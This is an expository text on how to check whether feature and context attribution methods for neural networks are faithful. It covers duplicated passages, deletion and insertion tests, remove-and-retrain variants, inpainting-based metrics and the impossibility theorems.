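ContextCite handles copies better than leave-one-out scores do, because some of its random removals take out a passage and its copy together, but it splits the credit between them. When Yuan and colleagues ran it on the text-only model, the listed passage got about a third of the score it would have had without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together got about the normal score.

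One remedy is to find the copies and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues used a vision-language model to search for them, and covering the copies it found had 78% of the effect of covering every annotated copy. Hierarchical search can also reveal copies within one paragraph, because the paragraph will score high while its individual sentences score near zero. No pattern of removals can show which copy the model used.

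### A fact the model already knows

A passage can also score near zero because the model learned its content in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this by training three models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts to control what the models knew. They prepared 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the training texts and three from texts not used in this training. They applied ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods, TracLLM and TokenShapley, to each model before and after the extra training.

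Scores from the three methods that use the response's log-probability shifted downwards after training, while scores from TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations, changed only slightly. The passage rankings changed for all four methods. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. The lowest agreement was close to the average of about 0.33 expected for two random orderings of six passages. Part of the disagreement may be noise, and repeating each method on an unchanged model would show how much.

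Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should give the passage the same rank in both cases, since it supports the answer either way. I think removal doesn't measure that kind of support. A leave-one-out score describes what a particular model would have done without the text, and the extra training changed that. The lower score can be correct, but it doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant.

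They also tested whether the scores could separate passages the model had trained on from new ones. The best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was very hard by design, because it used only questions that the trained model could answer without any passages. Such a model may not need any of the six, so removing them reveals little about whether it had trained on them.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) reports similar difficulty in telling whether a model took a claim from its prompt or remembered it. Leave-one-out scores reached an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models (0.5 is chance). On one of these models, ContextCite with 64 random removals got 0.51, compared with 0.54 for leave-one-out, so the extra runs didn't help.

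Removing the whole context takes only one more pass and can help to tell the two hard cases apart. If every passage scores near zero but the response becomes improbable without any of them, the passages probably repeat each other. If the response stays probable, the model had probably learned the answer in training. This check is far from reliable, though. In *Cited but Unused*, it gave an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.75.

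## Checking whether an attribution is correct

Looking at an attribution map tests only whether it convinces people, not whether it shows what the network used. A map that highlights the dog in a photograph labelled "dog" looks right even if the network used something else, such as a watermark. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, call a map plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasons.

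Measuring how well the map matches the object's outline has the same weakness, because networks also use the object's surroundings, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes features in order of attributed importance and measures how fast the prediction changes. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores the most important ones first. For example, an attribution map might rank the four patches of a photograph in the order head, body, ball, lawn. The table gives the probability of "dog" after each removal.

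| Order of removal | Intact | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, ball, lawn | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Lawn, ball, body, head | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The first row is the deletion test, where a lower average is better. The second row removes the least important patches first, so a higher average is better. It is also the insertion curve in reverse, because restoring the head first produces the same images in the opposite order. The average over all 24 possible orders is 0.53, so this ranking beats a random one in both tests.

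Both tests use only the order of the scores, so a map that gave the head 0.9 and the body 0.01 would get the same result as one that gave them 0.5 and 0.4. Each test also tries only five of the 16 combinations of patches, so it can miss errors that would show up in the others.

### The ranking of methods depends on the test

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ran such tests in 40 versions, one for each combination of five fills, four numbers of image segments and two networks. They used each version to rank several gradient-based and backward-pass methods and a random order. Removing the most important segments first gave 17 different rankings across the 40 versions, and removing the least important first gave 23.

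Integrated gradients, for example, ranked first or last among three common methods depending on how the test was run. When the removed segments were filled in from random training images, it ranked first if the most important segments were removed first, and last if the least important were. When a diffusion model generated the fill, the two results were reversed. A researcher who wanted to promote a particular method could therefore look for a version of the test in which it ranked first.

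Blücher and colleagues explain the disagreement by how much a fill damages the prediction when segments are removed in random order. If a harsh fill destroys the prediction after a few removals, a random order already gets a low average, so removing the most important segments first can hardly do better than chance, while removing the least important first can still do much better. With a mild fill, the opposite is true.

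To solve this, Blücher and colleagues subtract one average from the other and call the result the symmetric relevance gain. In the table, this gives 0.70 − 0.34 = 0.36. The gains over a random order, 0.19 in the first row and 0.17 in the second, also add up to 0.36, so the random baseline cancels out. With this measure, the 40 versions produced only seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Pihlgren and Främling graded their 300 versions by the same difference.

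Agreement between tests doesn't make them correct, however. All 40 versions cover segments and rerun the network, so they could share an error.

### When the test and the method use the same fill

A deletion test perturbs the input, and the attribution method it is used to evaluate may do the same. Suppose black patches push a network towards predicting "crossword puzzle". A method that uses black patches will give high scores wherever this happens, and a deletion test that also uses them will confirm those scores, so the missingness bias counts in the method's favour.

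Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage with Shapley values computed using different fills. When the test used the average colour, the Shapley values that also used it scored best, 0.044 ahead of those that used simple inpainting from the surrounding pixels. When the test used the inpainting, the inpainted Shapley values led by 0.070. The advantage didn't determine the whole ranking, because even the worst-matched Shapley values scored 0.40 in the inpainting test, while the best method of any other type scored 0.35. For text, Pham and colleagues found that switching the test between BERT's replacements and plain deletion can reverse the result.

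A method can also be trained directly to score well on the test. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do this openly in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, and state their assumption that a good score is desirable. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels of any photograph given to the classifier. For each training image, it keeps the top k pixels for a random k, fills the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjusts the second network to keep the class probability high. Because k is random, this raises the whole insertion curve.

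Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494 on the insertion average minus the deletion average, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It took 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE took 12.8 seconds. Although Ra-NEM was trained for this test, it came fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE.

Møller and colleagues tried to show that the result generalises by testing one classifier with all three fills, and Ra-NEM beat RISE each time. But Ra-NEM had been trained on all three, so a fill it had never seen would have been a better test. They also scrambled the classifier's weights and found that the maps changed almost completely, as they should if they depend on the classifier. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because Ra-NEM reads the classifier's internal activations, and a network trained to outline objects from the same activations would also fail after scrambling.

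### Retraining after removal: ROAR and GOAR

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a test from 2019, tries to avoid errors caused by unfamiliar inputs. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, describe and criticise it. The procedure is:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of each image's pixels, such as 30%, with a fixed value.
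3. Train a new model on the altered images and measure how far its accuracy falls below the original model's.

A larger fall is evidence for the attribution method. The new model was trained on images with blanked pixels, so the fall can't be due to the pixels being unfamiliar.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model, which differs from the original. Suppose two columns of a table are identical and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to the first column, so ROAR removes that column. The retrained model learns to use the second column and is just as accurate. An incorrect attribution that credited the second column would get the same result. ROAR therefore measures how much information the removed features held that the others lacked, and this may reveal little about the original model.

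The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map always outlines the bird, the blank area is bird-shaped, and the new model can learn to recognise that shape. A later version, remove-and-debias (ROAD), hides the outline by filling the gap with a noisy blend of the neighbouring pixels.

Park and colleagues add a geometric criticism of ROAR. If any one of several pixels is enough to tell two classes apart, accuracy falls only after all of them are removed, so ROAR cannot detect whether a method ranked them correctly. They demonstrated this with artificial data in which each of 64 features distinguished the classes. When they mixed increasing amounts of noise into the correct attributions, neither ROAR nor ROAD showed any difference. On two sets of small greyscale images, both tests rated every attribution method worse than random scores.

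Their alternative, GOAR, treats an attribution as a direction and subtracts it from the image, a little more at each step, instead of erasing whole pixels. It then adds slight noise and uses a diffusion model to clean up the result, which keeps the image realistic. Finally, it retrains the classifier and counts the images that the classifier has misclassified at any step so far.

Park and colleagues compared GOAR with six measures of agreement with known answers on three tabular datasets. GOAR's results correlated positively with all six on every dataset, though one correlation was only 0.15. ROAR's correlations were all negative, so it tended to rank worse attributions higher.

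GOAR still retrains the classifier, so the main objection applies to it too. When Park and colleagues left out the diffusion step, the retrained network responded to grid-like patterns that the original had not used, which shows that retraining can change what a network responds to. GOAR also suits gradients better than occlusion. A gradient gives a direction in which to change the pixels, but an occlusion score of 3 means that the logit fell by 3, and subtracting 3 from a pixel's brightness has no clear meaning. Park and colleagues accept that erasing pixels may be appropriate for ranking them.

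### Painting in the second choice

Cohen and colleagues avoid both retraining and blank patches by using the image generator Stable Diffusion. They mask the 10% to 50% of a photograph that the attribution map ranks highest, then use the generator to fill the gap with the classifier's second choice of class for that photograph. The map passes if the classifier's label changes to that second choice, but not if it changes to an unrelated class such as "jigsaw puzzle".

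After a pass, the same attribution method makes a new map for the second class from the altered photograph. The pass earns between 0 and 1 point, equal to the share of this map's most important area that lies either in the repainted region or in the area the method had already linked to the second class.

To compare their test with older ones, Cohen and colleagues measured how far each test separated real attribution methods from random maps, on a scale from 0 to 1:

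| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur pixels | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Paint in second choice | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The new test separates real methods from random maps better than the other tests do on the three convolutional networks, and about as well as blurring does on the vision transformer. But a test can rate real methods far above random maps and still rank the real methods in the wrong order. A map that only outlined the object would probably do well, because a wolf painted over a dog gives the classifier new evidence for "wolf", whatever it had used to recognise the dog. The scoring is also partly circular. A method that returned the same map for every photograph and class would get a full point for every pass.

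When the new test and an older one ranked maps differently, the 22 participants in a study strongly preferred the maps ranked higher by the new test. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that their test captures both faithfulness and plausibility, but the participants could judge only plausibility. The test also depends on an image generator, which could draw only 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes well enough for the ResNet and VGG experiments. None of the reported results cover occlusion, RISE or LIME.

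### Images with regions that cannot matter

Burns and colleagues measured false discoveries on synthetic data, where they knew the right answers. Rao and colleagues changed how the network processes real photographs so that they would know part of the right answer. They arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, passed each through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own final classifier. The score for the top left photograph therefore cannot depend on the other three, and any importance assigned to them is an error. To make such errors more likely, they put another photograph of the same class in the bottom right corner.

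The measure is the share of positive importance that falls on the correct photograph. It is 1 for a perfect map and 0.25 for an even spread. In 2,000 tests per method on each of two networks, occlusion with a 16-pixel square did well. This was almost guaranteed, because covering a disconnected photograph leaves the output unchanged, though small errors can arise where the square overlaps two photographs. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class, although one had no influence on the output.

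RISE did poorly. Rao and colleagues attribute this to its random masks, because pixels outside the correct photograph get credit for whatever the same mask leaves visible inside that photograph. RISE also gives irrelevant pixels a nonzero score, as in the OR and AND examples. If the average score is 0.6 in the correct photograph and 0.5 in the other three, the correct photograph gets only 0.6/2.1, or 29%, of the total importance. Converting the scores to Banzhaf values should remove much of this error.

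Passing the test does not show that a map is right within the correct photograph, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Raw gradients passed almost perfectly because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero. On ordinary grids, where the network reads all four photographs together, raw gradients were spread almost evenly across all four. However, highlighting a second photograph in an ordinary grid may not be an error. In one such grid, occlusion highlighted dogs of two species for a single label, and the network may have used both.

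### Occlusion, RISE and LIME across eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published scores for these three methods, computed on 1,000 photographs with one convolutional network and seven vision transformers of different designs. The table averages the scores over the eight networks.

| Method | Highest point inside the object's box | Faithfulness estimate | Sensitivity | Seconds per image |
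|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.84 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 11.0 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| LIME | 0.87 | −0.07 | 1.78 | 1.5 |

The first column measures plausibility more than faithfulness. High scores are easy to get because the boxes cover 59% of the average image, and a random point scored 0.61. Occlusion scored 0.95 on the convolutional network, but 0.76 on the standard transformer and only 0.66 on another, which is barely above chance. LIME varied less, from 0.80 to 0.94. Some of Grad-CAM's perfect scores fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 on a stricter measure, the share of importance inside the object's exact outline. Nishankar and colleagues did not apply this measure to occlusion, RISE or LIME.

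The faithfulness estimate measures how well the scores agree with the change in output as groups of pixels are removed. The best of the three averages is only 0.11, and the sign changes from one network to another. There was no significant difference between the methods on a similar measure, faithfulness correlation (p = 0.57). The procedure may have lowered some results, because it took the absolute value of every map before scoring, which made a patch that counted against the class look like evidence for it.

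Sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the photograph changes slightly, so a lower value is better. RISE was the most stable of the three methods, but it also produced the most evenly spread maps, and a nearly flat map has little that can change.

### The impossibility theorems

A score can be computed perfectly and still fail to answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that meet two conditions:

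- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output for the input minus the average output over a baseline, which may be one reference input or a whole dataset.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both. The theorem also requires a type of model flexible enough to follow any piecewise linear function away from the input, as ReLU networks can. And the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about.

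Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. Let sensitivity now mean the chance that a rule recognises a falling model, and specificity the chance that it recognises a rising one, each for the model on which the rule does worst. For any rule that uses only the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "falling" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule can guarantee a better combination of the two than such guesses.

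A feature's attribution score can satisfy completeness without showing how a small change in that feature would affect the output. Let f(x) = x, and let g rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then fall with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so completeness forces a score of 1 for both. Yet increasing x slightly from 1 raises f and lowers g, so a loan applicant who took the positive score as advice to increase x would be misled if the model were g.

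The score of 1 is still correct as a comparison with the baseline. The theorem shows that, in general, we cannot infer from such scores how the model behaves near the input, or even whether it responds to small changes in a feature. The inference can still work for restricted types of model, such as linear models, where the scores reveal the direction.

Because the theorem covers the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they don't show how well the methods work on patches.

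### Does occlusion escape the theorems?

Occluding one feature at a time with a fixed fill is linear. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, replacing a feature changes only its own term, so the other features don't affect its score. But the theorem as stated doesn't cover occlusion, because occlusion isn't complete. Its scores for AND add up to twice the change in the output.

The same limit applies to occlusion, even though its scores need not add up, because the counterexample needs only one feature. With a fill of 0, the occlusion score at x = 1 is f(1) − f(0) = 1 for the first model and g(1) − g(0) = 1 for the second. Adding features that neither model uses changes nothing, since they all score 0. The construction works for any two behaviours near the input, provided that the fill lies outside that range and the model is flexible enough to take any value at the fill.

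The exception is a fill inside that range. Replacing 1 with 1.1 gives an output of 1.1 for f and 0.9 for g, which distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct check, in which the user states the question precisely and runs the model on the relevant inputs. The check can take many runs if features have to change together. The researchers calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect at least 90% of cases where a smooth model responds to small changes in ten watermark pixels. A narrower question needs far fewer. To find out whether a watermark makes a network output "dog", a developer can add it to a few hundred photographs of cats and count how many labels change.
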